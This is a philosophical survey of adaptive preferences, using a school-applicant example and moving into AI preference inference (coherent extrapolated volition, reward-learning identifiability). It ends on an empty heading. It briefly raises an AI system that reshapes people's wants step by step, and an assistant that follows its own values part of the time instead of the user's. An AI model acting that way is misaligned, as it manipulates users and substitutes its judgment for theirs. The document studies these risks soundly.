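It is also unclear why satisfying the preference should benefit her less. Enoch points out that if preferences are like itches, their history is irrelevant, since scratching helps whatever caused the itch. If preferences instead matter because they respond to good reasons, a bad history would count against them, but then we might as well ask directly what is good for her.

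One could conclude that adaptation explains nothing about how well someone is doing. If malnutrition is bad for people whatever they want, then it is bad for the woman who eats too little, and we don't need to know how she came to accept it. If instead getting what they want is what is good for people, then eating less is good for her, and calling her preference adaptive gives us no reason to make an exception.

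The best reply, I think it is fair to say,

 is that we also use people's wants as evidence of what is good for them, and adaptation can weaken that evidence. An example with invented numbers shows how. Before asking a student anything, we think the local school is as likely as not to be the better one for her. Among students who could attend either school, 80 per cent of those better suited to the local school prefer it, and so do 30 per cent of those better suited to the selective one. If one of these students prefers the local school, the chance that it suits her better rises from 50 per cent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 per cent. Among students who have long been shut out of the selective school, 90 per cent prefer the local one, whichever would suit them. When one of them says she prefers it, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

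This reply supports discounting a preference as evidence, but the student may still gain something from getting what she wants. She might be happier at a school she chose, even if the other would have taught her more.

Nussbaum gives another reason not to dismiss such wants entirely. She argues that respecting people includes thinking that "the fact that they reach out for something has itself some importance". Enoch replies that we don't show a woman respect by going along with preferences that her oppressors gave her. This reply is persuasive when we know where her preferences came from, but we are usually guessing.

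### Endorsing a want on reflection

The philosopher Donald Bruckner would leave the judgement to the person who has the preference. In 2009 he argued that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own considered view of a preference distinguishes these from the rest. In a footnote to *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), he added that she should reflect on how she came to have the preference as well as on what it is for. Suppose someone reminded the applicant that she gave up on the selective school after years of hearing that it wasn't for people like her. If she thought this over and still preferred the local school, her preference would count like any other under Bruckner's test.

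But the same circumstances may also have shaped her reflection. Enoch imagines that the woman who eats too little wholeheartedly approves of her sacrifice and has no wish to rebel against it. Her approval seems to make her less free. Pettigrew describes how circumstances could also shape the reflection of the gay man whose religious community would expel him. He first comes to prefer relationships with women. Then, because the community also limits what kind of person he can be, he comes to prefer being someone with that preference.

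Enoch does allow that people can make such a preference their own. A woman might understand that injustice shaped what she wants and endorse the preference anyway, though he adds that her motives for endorsing it should not themselves come from the injustice. He and Bruckner therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both think reflection can make an adaptive preference count. Enoch's added condition is reasonable, but it is hard to see how anyone could check it, because her motives also have a history.

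### Disability

Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and many people without disabilities find this hard to believe. One way to explain the reports away is to say that disabled people have adapted to having less.

In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the mere-difference view of disability. Roughly, this is the view that disability doesn't make a person worse off, while the bad-difference view is that it does (Crawley 2022, *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*). Kahane and Savulescu object that Barnes has not explained away their conviction that causing disability is wrong. She replies that they misread her view and overlook the special problems of knowledge in debates about disability.

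One of these problems is deciding whose word to take. Barnes has argued against treating disabled people's preferences as adaptive. Their case differs from that of Sen's widows, whose reports about their health we had reason to doubt because we had other evidence about it. Whether disabled people's lives are worse is itself in dispute, so a critic who dismisses their reports on the grounds that they have settled for a worse life has assumed the answer. Without other evidence, calling the reports adaptive gives no reason to doubt them. It may also add to an injustice by again ignoring people who have often been ignored.

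People who become disabled as adults have lived both with and without a disability. Someone disabled from birth has not, as the critic could point out, but neither have most of the people who doubt her. Enoch mentions research in which people with colostomy bags, which collect waste after bowel surgery, reported being happier than they had expected. Their fears were therefore a poor guide to life with the bag. People with permanent bags were also happier than people with temporary ones, which suggests that the first group had got used to theirs.

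Yet the patients with permanent colostomy bags would still have preferred to live without one, even though their happiness had adjusted. So a high rating of one's own life doesn't show that one's preferences have adapted, and we can't dismiss the rating on that ground. It also doesn't show that a person has lost nothing. Someone who holds the bad-difference view could say that these patients' preferences are evidence of a real loss. Barnes's supporters could answer that we can learn little about deafness or blindness from colostomy bags, and that people can prefer to be without something that doesn't make their lives worse overall.

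Jessica Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, thinks that part of the dispute comes from using one term for two problems. A preference may be a poor guide either to what is good for a person or to what society owes her. For example, a wheelchair user might have no interest in the town library because it has always had steps, and she may be entirely right that her life is good without it. The town should still build a ramp, because her lack of interest doesn't cancel her claim to use a public building. Begon argues that we can say this without questioning anyone's rationality.

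Her distinction answers the worry that theories like Nussbaum's insult disabled people, but it doesn't settle what the town owes its residents. If the town's wheelchair users would all prefer better buses to the ramp, a council that ignored them and built the ramp would be making much the same mistake as people who don't believe what wheelchair users say about their own lives.

### Benefit, interference and consent

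People easily confuse three questions about a want: whether it is good for the person, whether others may interfere with it, and whether it makes her consent valid. John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* that men had used education to make women want to submit. But in *On Liberty* he opposed using force to end polygamy among the Mormons, because it was voluntary "on the part of the women concerned". Enoch criticises Mill for treating this voluntariness as decisive, but also suggests a more generous reading, in which Mill was pointing out that such a marriage might be a woman's best available option.

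Enoch holds that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice against the person shaped it in the right way. The more serious the injustice and the larger its role, the less autonomous the preference. Not every causal link counts. Someone who learns to love the piano because her kidnapper happened to keep one in the room can still love it freely after her release. The teenager who gave up composing doesn't have a less autonomous preference on this view either, because her limited talent wasn't an injustice against her.

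For the woman who eats too little, this has different consequences for each question:

- **Benefit.** Her life doesn't gain the value that comes from directing it herself, because the commitment she is acting on came from people who wronged her.
- **Interference.** One of the usual reasons to leave her alone becomes weaker or disappears. But that is not itself a reason to interfere.
- **Consent.** If she agrees to give up her food, her agreement may not make it acceptable for her husband to take it.

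There are still strong reasons not to force her to eat. Forcing her would take away her right to the last word about her own body, which Enoch treats as a separate part of autonomy. Such interventions also often fail, and outsiders may be wrong about what she wants and why. A government would usually do better to change the conditions that lead women to go hungry.

On consent, Enoch compares two versions of the would-be composer. If she turned to philosophy because she lacked talent and then told a friend to take her instruments, the friend could take them. If she turned to philosophy because someone had lied to her about her talent, her permission might not have its full force, even if the friend had no part in the lie. Enoch also points out that people consent to one thing rather than another. A woman who would rather be a man's third wife than stay unmarried has agreed to marry him rather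 than be single, but she hasn't agreed to have only those two options.

Pettigrew gives two kinds of counterexample to Enoch's view. In one, a gay man who values self-reliance joins an activist group only because he can't fight homophobia alone. Over time he comes to prefer working with others, and would now choose it even if he could succeed by himself. Oppression shaped this preference, but it hardly seems less his own. In the other, a sexist society lets boys do as they please but corrects girls when they are cruel or selfish. The girls grow up with better values than the boys, and it would be odd to say the girls' values are not their own.

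Enoch could say that the activist has made the preference his own, or that oppression shaped it in the wrong way to count, as with the piano. But he admits he has no full account of what the right way is. Until someone supplies one, his view doesn't help us much with the cases we are unsure about.

Pettigrew also thinks Enoch's view may be circular. He imagines a society that gives women caring roles and men self-interested ones, where both come to want their roles. Whether this society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether these wants are adaptive in a bad way, which on Enoch's view depends on whether the society is unjust. This is a serious problem if we judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. It is less serious if we have another standard, such as whether women may take the roles given to men, and Enoch says we can usually rely on clear cases of injustice. Like Nussbaum,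 he then needs a view of what people are owed before he can say which wants to discount.

Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) examines how pressure shapes what people want. Suppose you offer a guest an ornament from your shelf because your family punished you whenever you wanted anything for yourself. Pettigrew thinks it would be somewhat wrong for the guest to take it. You learned to want what others demanded as a way to stay safe, which left you little room to decide for yourself. In another case, a patient agrees to a dangerous operation because everything she has read and heard taught her that a life without work is worthless. She had room to decide but no access to other ways of thinking.

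He contrasts these with Holt, who never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and society. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood, and games that once seemed dull now seem like a way of growing close. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew considers the consent fully effective, because the new preference came from paying close attention to what being a parent is like, not from the pressure that led to the first child.

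This also fits the activist and explains why a preference shaped by injustice can still count. But Holt can't stop being a parent, and people have a strong motive to think well of what they can't undo. Other people, and perhaps Holt too, might be unable to tell whether Holt has learned to value parenthood or is just making the best of it.

### Who gets to say?

All these accounts of autonomy require someone to judge whether a deprived person's wants are really her own. The philosopher Serene Khader objects in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that an aid worker who thinks a woman's preferences are not autonomous has an excuse to stop listening to her. Khader would instead define adaptive preferences as ones that keep people from flourishing. On this definition, eating too little is a problem because it harms the woman, and we can say so while treating her as someone who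 chose reasonably from poor options.

Khader calls her approach to helping such people deliberative perfectionism. Outsiders may start from a view of what a good life involves, but they should work with the people concerned to decide what to do, and begin by assuming that those people want to flourish. This avoids having to trace where a want came from, but it requires a view of flourishing that people from different cultures can accept. They may agree more easily about hunger than about marriage or religion.

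Enoch answers that saying injustice shaped a woman's wants does not insult her, since the fault lies with those who treated her unjustly. He adds that whether this is true is a separate question from whether we should announce it. Khader, however, worries about what officials and aid workers will do with the idea, which they could misuse even if it were true.

*Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion, asked people about a story in which a woman endures violence at home. Respondents often thought that she had adapted, but they tended to see her attitude as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. Their answers varied with their gender and politics, but not with the story's cultural setting. Popular opinion can't settle whether her consent is valid, but it suggests that people can believe someone has adapted without thinking that she is irrational or has lost her autonomy. Some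 respondents tended to blame her for the situation. Seeing a woman as free to choose may protect her from being ignored, but it can also make it easier to blame her for what someone else does to her.

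## Whether counterfactual wants should count instead

If people's present wants are a poor guide because limited options shaped them, a learner could ask what they would want under better conditions, as Baber in effect does with Nussbaum's villagers. But "better conditions" can mean several things, and the answer often depends on which one is meant.

### Four versions of what she would want

Take the applicant who left the selective school off her list. We could ask which school:

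- she would choose if the selective one offered her a place today
- she would prefer after a year at the selective one
- she would prefer now if the selective one had always been open to her
- a fully informed, reflective version of herself would want for her

The table gives the answers for five applicants who all handed in the same list.

| Applicant | Offered a place today | After a year there | If it had always been open | Informed self's wish for her |
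|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted it, but it was closed to her | Selective | Selective | Selective | Selective |
| Gave up on it, but would soon settle in | Local | Selective | Selective | Selective |
| Gave up on it, and is now far behind its pupils | Local | Local | Selective | Local |
| Never wanted it, but gets used to anything | Local | Selective | Local | Local |
| Played safe, and would hate it if she got in | Selective | Local | Selective | Local |

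Both applicants who gave up on the school would turn down a place today, but they would want one if it had always been open to them. One of them, however, has missed three years of lessons that the school's pupils have had. She would spend her time there struggling to catch up, so a place no longer suits her, though it would have if the school had always been open to her.

The applicant who gets used to anything would approve of either the selective school or the local one after a year there. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, recalls that Prussian kings had to push their subjects into eating potatoes, which they later preferred to other staples. Their later preference doesn't show that the kings were right to insist, because people might have grown just as fond of something else.

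Questions about what someone would want also need more detail before they have definite answers. The answer may depend on the time, since a new pupil might be miserable in October and happy by June. It may also depend on why the school had always been open to her. With different admission rules, she might have had much the same childhood, but with rich parents she would probably have had different friends and ambitions.

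### The case for informed wants

Some corrections to what people want are hard to object to. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. Sobel also imagines having no desire for pineapple, although he would love it if he tried it. Examples like these led many philosophers to full-information theories of well-being, which say that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew what her options would be like.

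Sobel counts Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among the supporters of this approach. Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Harsanyi asked what people would prefer if they had all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible. Both accounts take their standard from the person herself, which is the attraction of revealed preference, but they allow that she can be wrong about what would benefit her.

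In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) explains why Railton's version is more complicated. Besides the facts, a person might need the ability to understand them and experience of the lives she is comparing. But someone with all of that could be very different from her. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self would want a difficult mathematical problem to work on, which would be little use to the labourer.

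Railton treats a person's informed self as an adviser and asks what the adviser would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's circumstances. An adviser who had acquired a taste for fine wine could want an expensive bottle for herself and still not recommend one to an actual self who couldn't taste the difference.

Enoch objected in 2005 that people who think wants determine what is good for us have no reason to correct those wants. As Sobel explains the objection, we change a watch's battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to fix. So anyone who corrects a person's wants seems to have some other standard of what is good for her.

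Sobel replies that the corrections are about the options. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we would have her clean her palate between flavours, which we could do without any view on which flavour she should prefer. When someone wants a thing because she is mistaken about what it is like, in a sense she doesn't want the thing itself.

This reply gives us a good reason to tell the applicant what the selective school is like, but not a reason to ignore her preference once she knows. Suppose she spends a week there, talks to pupils like herself, and still prefers the local school. Her preference is now a response to the two schools as they are, even if a different childhood would have changed it.

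### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they were better informed. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

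Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI first work out this volition, then use it to determine what people would want an AI to do. If they would not want an AI that followed their extrapolated wishes, it should replace itself or shut down. He called the proposal provisional and said he might abandon it within a year.

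Yudkowsky named three things that can go wrong when extrapolating what someone wants:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain without a banana but not want one if she had it.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

For the applicant, the distance would be short if she ruled out the selective school because she didn't know about its free bus. It would be longer if she needed a year of encouragement to see the school's appeal, and longer still if only a version of her with a quite different life could see it.

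Yudkowsky thought an AI should need much stronger grounds for acting on a distant "yes" than on a distant "no". Suppose there were an 80 per cent chance that our far-off future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought that would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's life with them. The same rule would favour keeping a place open for the applicant over making her take it.

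Yudkowsky was stricter about people who want to help a friend. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating what others want and too fond of running other people's lives. He thought a very powerful AI needs different precautions, since it could do terrible harm by granting a foolish wish. An assistant that helps someone with school applications seems more like the person helping Fred. It can prevent only limited harm by overruling her, and it could easily be wrong about her.

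### One informed self or several?

Full-information theories assume that there is one informed self to ask. Sobel argued in 1994 that such a self may be impossible. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, a person would have to experience each one as someone who had never been kissed, which she can do only once. The order of experiences could also affect how an adviser compares schools. An adviser who went to the selective school first might find the local one dull, while one who went to the local school first might find the selective one cold.

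The philosopher Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates it with the choice between a life of sympathy for others and a life of ignoring their feelings. A person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she might have no settled character on which to base a preference.

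Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her objection applies only to theories that require the adviser to know everything. A theory based on what the person would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing might avoid this objection.

This more modest version still needs an account of how the adviser gets from her own wants to advice. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require, and who now wants her actual self to convert too. We could rule this out by requiring the adviser to care about her actual self's well-being, but well-being is what the theory was supposed to define.

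The difficulty matters less to someone making a decision than to someone looking for a definition. If every reasonable way of informing the applicant leads her to prefer the selective school, we don't need to know which informed self is right. If different ways lead her to prefer different schools, it's better to admit that she has no single informed want than to pick the version we like.

### Abundance shapes wants too

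Asking what the applicant would have wanted if she had never gone without may not avoid these problems, because people with plenty of options are also products of their circumstances. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wants to solve a mathematical puzzle about patterns on a grid. Even if the hunter-gatherer would have cared about the puzzle had he grown up with computers, that would hardly show that he has been missing it, or that the computer scientist's wants are more authentic than his.

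A child from a rich family may want the selective school because everyone she knows went there. She has never seriously considered the local school, so in that respect her wants are as narrow as those of the applicant who gave up. To find out what the applicant would want with better options, we should compare her with children who knew pupils at both schools. If we only imagined her with rich parents, we might remove the effects of poverty but introduce those of snobbery.

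Children who know more about both schools are better guides because of that knowledge, so this is again an argument for counting informed wants. But their circumstances still shaped what they want, and someone still has to decide which features of the applicant's life to change in the comparison.

### What anyone could find out

We can find out fairly easily what she would choose today by making her a real offer. In Paris, the bonus for low-income students came close to this, at least for those who understood it. It is harder to predict what she would want after a year at the selective school. Where a school admits pupils by lottery, researchers could compare winners with losers a year later, since the two groups should start out alike on average. But students who had given up on the school would not have entered the lottery, so the comparison would leave out the people we most want to know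 about.

The applicant may not be able to predict her future wants either. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* describes the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that a person can't judge even roughly how valuable an experience would feel without having it. Paul applies this to trying durian fruit and to having a child. If Paul is right, the applicant can't work out what the selective school would be like for her, however carefully she reads its brochure.

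Sobel points out that we ask locals which restaurants are good if their tastes are likely to match ours. The applicant could likewise ask pupils from neighbourhoods like hers. Their answers would help less if the school changes what pupils value, since they would be judging it by standards she doesn't yet have. Nobody can observe what she would have wanted with a different past, or what a fully informed version of her would advise. To estimate either, we depend on comparisons with other people and assumptions about how similar they are to her.

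### Wants she may not recognise, and options she still can't have

The applicant might not care what an ideal adviser would want for her, even if we could work it out. In Norlin's example, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. Rosati argued that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and that an adviser with different emotional capacities may not provide that connection.

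Sobel answers that a want can fit someone who doesn't have it yet. If he would like butter pecan ice cream once he tasted it, that is a fact about him as he is now. By this test, the selective school suits the applicant if she would soon settle in, but not if she would have to become a different person to enjoy it.

Shemmer suggests a further condition, that an adviser should never give advice she couldn't justify, even in principle, to the actual person. The person needn't follow the reasoning herself, as long as somebody she has good reason to trust could. This seems a sensible demand on anyone who claims to know what another person would really want. If no teacher, older pupil or relative whom the applicant trusts could see why she should go to the selective school, an assistant shouldn't press her to go.

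But suppose everyone agrees that she would have loved the school, and it will not admit her. Persuading her to want it again would then only give her something to regret. In Baber's ranking for Jayamma, this corresponds to keeping the same job and adding frustration.

The counterfactual want can still be useful to anyone who can change her options. City officials could consider it when deciding whether to add places, and an assistant could look for a school that would accept her and that has what she would have liked about the original, such as an orchestra. Neither would first have to make her want to attend the original school again.

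### When each option grows on people

People can also come to prefer whichever option they have. Suppose school A is worth 1 to a student and school B is worth 1.3, but the school she attends gains 0.5 because she is used to it. The table shows how she would rate both schools after a few years at either one, and what would change if B were worth 2.

| B's value without familiarity | School she is used to | Her rating of A | Her rating of B | School she prefers |
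|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | A | 1.5 | 1.3 | A |
| 1.3 | B | 1 | 1.8 | B |
| 2 | A | 1.5 | 2 | B |
| 2 | B | 1 | 2.5 | B |

When B is worth 2, she would prefer it whichever school she was used to. When it is worth 1.3, she would want to stay at whichever school she was used to. One could settle this case by removing the familiarity bonus, which would put B ahead by 1.3 to 1.

But we shouldn't automatically prefer the values without the familiarity bonus. The bonus may come from having friends and knowing which teacher to ask for help, which are real advantages. Values without it measure how good each school is for a newcomer, and pupils don't stay newcomers for long. If A's bonus were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the pupil would eventually be better off at A (1.9 against 1.8), even though B would still be better for a newcomer. If the bonus came instead from a false belief that pupils at the other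 school are snobs, we should ignore it.

With the original numbers, the best argument for moving from A to B is that the student would be better off over time. If she takes a year to get used to B, she loses 0.2 in that year and gains 0.3 in each later year, for a net gain of 0.7 over four years. This assumes that we can compare how well things go for her before and after her tastes change, but choices alone don't show that we can.

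A learner also couldn't recover the values without familiarity from her choices, even if it knew exactly how strongly she preferred one school from each starting point. Someone used to A puts A ahead by 0.2, and someone used to B puts B ahead by 0.8. These figures fit a lead of 0.3 for B and a familiarity bonus of 0.5 for each school. They fit equally well if the schools are worth the same to a newcomer and the bonuses are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. If familiarity never makes a school less attractive, the true difference could be anything from a lead of 0.2 for A to a lead of 0.8 for B. But when B is worth 2, even someone used to A puts B ahead by 0.5, and her familiarity with A can only have reduced that lead, so the learner can be sure that B is better for a newcomer.

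### Improvements that never run in a circle

Von Weizsäcker developed a way to compare options like A and B without first removing the effects of habit. He asks whether someone could get from one to the other by a series of steps, each of which she would welcome given what she was used to at the time.

Suppose that in a third arrangement, C, the student stays at A but takes some classes at B. C is worth 1.15 to a newcomer. Because C resembles both schools, someone used to either A or B gives C a bonus of 0.4, and someone used to C gives A and B the same bonus.

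- A student used to A rates C at 1.55 and A at 1.5, so she accepts C.
- Once used to C, she rates B at 1.7 and C at 1.65, so she accepts B.
- Once used to B, she rates B at 1.8, C at 1.55 and A at 1, so she stays.

She would have refused to go directly from A to B, but she can get there in two steps that she welcomes, and no step she would welcome leads back. Von Weizsäcker would call these two steps an improvement sequence, and in that sense B is better than A.

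The method would be useless if such sequences could end at the option they started from, since every option would then be better than itself. His first theorem gives conditions that prevent this, mainly that someone who prefers y to x when she is used to x must still prefer y once she is used to y. He calls such preferences adaptive, by which he means any attachment to what one has, whether or not better options were available. His other term, preference conservatism, is less confusing.

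The condition is not enough by itself. In one of von Weizsäcker's examples, a person likes B best and C least when she is used to A, C best and A least when she is used to B, and A best and B least when she is used to C. She goes from A to B to C and back to A, welcoming every step, although her preferences satisfy the condition throughout. He therefore also assumes that preferences change smoothly, that more of everything is always better, and that habit alters tastes in a regular pattern.

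He also gives a shorter proof that needs a stronger assumption. Let U(x; y) be the value of x to someone used to y, and suppose that nobody values x more than someone already used to it. If she moves from x to y to z and welcomes each step, then

U(x; x) < U(y; x) ≤ U(y; y) < U(z; y) ≤ U(z; z)

Each step she welcomes raises the value of what she has, and getting used to it can only raise that value further. Such steps can never lead her back to x, because the value of x to someone used to it would have to be greater than itself. In the example with the three arrangements, the values rise from 1.5 to 1.65 to 1.8.

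Von Weizsäcker's second theorem works in the other direction. Suppose preferences are smooth, more is always better, no improvement sequence leads back to its starting point, and what someone ends up buying on a given budget does not depend on her initial habits. Then there is a scale on which y ranks above x exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. The scale looks like an ordinary utility function and does not change with her habits, so an economist could use it to judge whether her situation had improved even though her preferences had changed.

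Schools don't always meet these conditions. Without the halfway arrangement C, a student at A and a student at B would each stay where they were, so where they end up depends on where they start. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that people in such cases may get stuck with something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best available. His 2013 model also covers only the effects of a person's own past consumption, so it leaves out the applicant who gave up because others had told her for years that the school wasn't for people like her.

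More controversially, he assumes that people would rather go through an improvement sequence than stay put, even knowing that their wants will change along the way. A student at A might refuse to take classes at B because she sees that they would lead her to transfer there, and she now rates B below A. Someone with strong religious beliefs might avoid an interesting group of sceptics for the same kind of reason. It matters whether such refusals are reasonable, because an AI system that can alter what people want could lead them step by step to something they would have refused at the start.

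### Choosing an outlook

In von Weizsäcker's model, what people consume changes their preferences. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) instead models people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Such a person evaluates the future from both her current worldview and the one she expects to have. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight each worldview gets.

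In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues analyse a case with two possible actions and a range of worldviews from 0 to 1. Someone with worldview α chooses a new worldview α′ to maximise

(1 − λ)U(α′, z(α′)) + λU(α, z(α′))

Here z(α′) is what she will do once she has the new worldview, U is how good that seems from a given worldview, and λ is the weight on her current worldview. The researchers prove that she will move to one of the extremes, 0 below some threshold and 1 above it.

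Suppose a wholly ambitious student values the selective school at 10 and the local one at 4, while a wholly home-loving student values them at 2 and 8. An applicant who is 40 per cent ambitious rates the schools at the weighted averages, 5.2 and 6.4, so she now prefers the local one. If λ, the weight on her current ratings, is 0.5, becoming wholly ambitious and going to the selective school scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.2, or 7.6. Becoming wholly home-loving and going to the local school scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6.4, or 7.2, so she chooses the first option. If λ is 0.8, the scores are 6.16 and 6.72, and she chooses the second.

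If she can't attend the selective school, ambition only makes the local school seem worse. So in this example she would become wholly home-loving, no matter how ambitious she had been, as long as she gave any weight to her future outlook. She is like the fox who decides the grapes are sour, except that she has reasons for the change and may know what they are.

The theory explains how someone might change her outlook, but not which outlook an outsider should use to judge her welfare. We could use her own λ, since it reflects how she balances her present and future views. But the people who limited her options may have shaped λ too. Someone like the host in Pettigrew's ornament example, who learned to want what others demanded, might give her current outlook almost no weight, and we would hardly respect her more by doing the same.

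We could instead compare the 10 that the ambitious student assigns to her place at the selective school with the 8 that the home-loving student assigns to hers at the local school, but only by assuming that a point of satisfaction is equal under both outlooks. We needed the same assumption to add up the student's gains and losses after moving from A to B. Von Weizsäcker's longer proofs avoid it by comparing options from only one standpoint at a time, so they can't rank two schools when nobody would willingly leave either and there is no option in between.

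## What a learner should do when it cannot tell

Even if a city had decided how much weight to give to wants that applicants have abandoned, an AI assistant reading an applicant's list would still need to know whether she had abandoned any. The assistant can't learn this from the list, and without further assumptions it couldn't learn it from a complete record of everything she ever did.

### Why watching her for longer may not help

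Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour. The planner covers her skills, habits and biases. A learner sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both parts from it. To give the learner every advantage, they assume it already knows what she would do in every situation. Even then, these three explanations always fit:

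- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it.
- She wants nothing, and acts from fixed habit.
- She dislikes everything she does, and always picks what she likes least.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because each of these is only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of someone's wants and biases is much longer. It also doesn't rule out the person who reliably picks what she hates, since reversing both R and p leaves the realistic account about as simple as before. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner can't get by on observation alone and also needs what they call normative assumptions about what people want or how they choose. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so humans must share some of these assumptions.

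One learner might conclude that years of discouragement changed what the applicant wants, while another might conclude that she still wants the selective school but has a bias against asking for places that seem meant for other people. If both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, no observation can distinguish between them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming resource rationality, which means treating people's mistakes as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. A learner that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer, and would have little reason to accept perverse explanations, such as that someone always picks what she likes least. The assumption helps less with the applicant, because someone who never wanted the selective school and someone who has stopped wanting it may both have thought carefully about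 their choice.

### How much a wrong assumption matters

Reward inference can still work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that estimated drivers' tastes from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But most roads are open to most drivers, and the system recommends the kinds of routes it has already seen people choose. It is harder for a learner to predict what someone would do with options she has never had.

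Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner's assumptions about how a person chooses will never be exactly right. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A learner that assumed she could see both concluded that the distant reward was not much better.

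Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a tiny error in the model of how they choose can produce a huge error in the inferred values. But their proof needs a bias that affects exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in real life. They also proved that, under a further condition, the expected squared error in the values is at most 2/c times the average error in the model, where c measures how sharply the probability of a choice changes with the person's values.

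The condition roughly requires that, as someone values a thing more, an action that has become less attractive to her doesn't become more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, valuing chocolate more should never make her switch back to vanilla. Many ordinary biases satisfy this condition, but sour grapes might not. In the experiments by Kay and colleagues, people adjusted their ratings only when the outcome mattered to them. If the same is true of schools, a student who mildly wanted the selective school might still ask for it, while one who badly wanted it might have talked herself out of it. As the original desire grew stronger, a student would become less likely to choose the local school and then more likely again. In that case, small errors in the learner's model might have large effects.

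### Evidence that separates the readings

A learner can do better if it sees what happens when her situation changes. The table relies on a mild normative assumption, that she takes what she wants when doing so is free and safe. In the lottery, the city draws names from all its pupils, including those who didn't apply, and offers the winners a place at the selective school.

| Why the school is missing from her list | She wins a place in the lottery | The rules stop rewarding shading | Years pass after the school opens to everyone | Someone asks which school she would choose if sure of a place |
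|---|---|---|---|---|
| She never wanted it | Declines | Still leaves it off | Still declines | Local |
| It was closed to her | Accepts | May leave it off, since it would still reject her | Asks for it from the start | Selective |
| Listing it would cost her a safer place | Accepts | Adds it | Asks for it from the start | Selective, if she trusts that her answer won't affect her place |
| She has stopped wanting it | Declines | Still leaves it off | May begin to ask for it | Local |

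The lottery and the change of rules together identify the applicant who was shading and the one who had no chance. The only way to tell the applicant who never wanted the school from the one who has stopped wanting it is to observe them over time, and even that is unreliable. An applicant who has stopped wanting the school may never want it again. Someone who never wanted it may grow to like it, as the Prussians did with potatoes, and look as if she had recovered an old want.

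She may also just be learning what the school is like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that when people are still finding out what suits them, and a learner knows only that their mistakes become negligible on average over time, it can in general identify the action they prefer in each situation but not how they rank the others. It would therefore learn that she prefers the local school, but not how close the selective one came to being her preference.

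A city could learn more by varying when it promises children a place at the school. Suppose it promises a place to some children at age 8 and to others at age 14, choosing them at random, and asks everyone to decide at 14. If 40 per cent of the first group accept and 25 per cent of the second, then at least 15 per cent of the second group declined a place they would have accepted had they known about it since they were 8. Discouragement, friendships or how the children prepared might explain the difference, and the experiment would not show which children were affected. Because these children make up at least a fifth of those in the second group who declined, an assistant talking to one who declined would know only that there was at least a one-in-five chance that the child would have accepted an earlier promise.

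All this evidence has to come from her own choices. If an AI assistant fills in her forms, the records may mix her wants with the assistant's tendencies. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) models an assistant that follows its user's values some of the time and its own the rest. Using only the assistant's choices, a researcher can usually recover both sets of values but can't tell which set is the user's. An assistant that follows her values 70 per cent of the time leaves the same records as one that follows them 30 per cent of the time if the two sets of values are swapped.

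### Where asking fails

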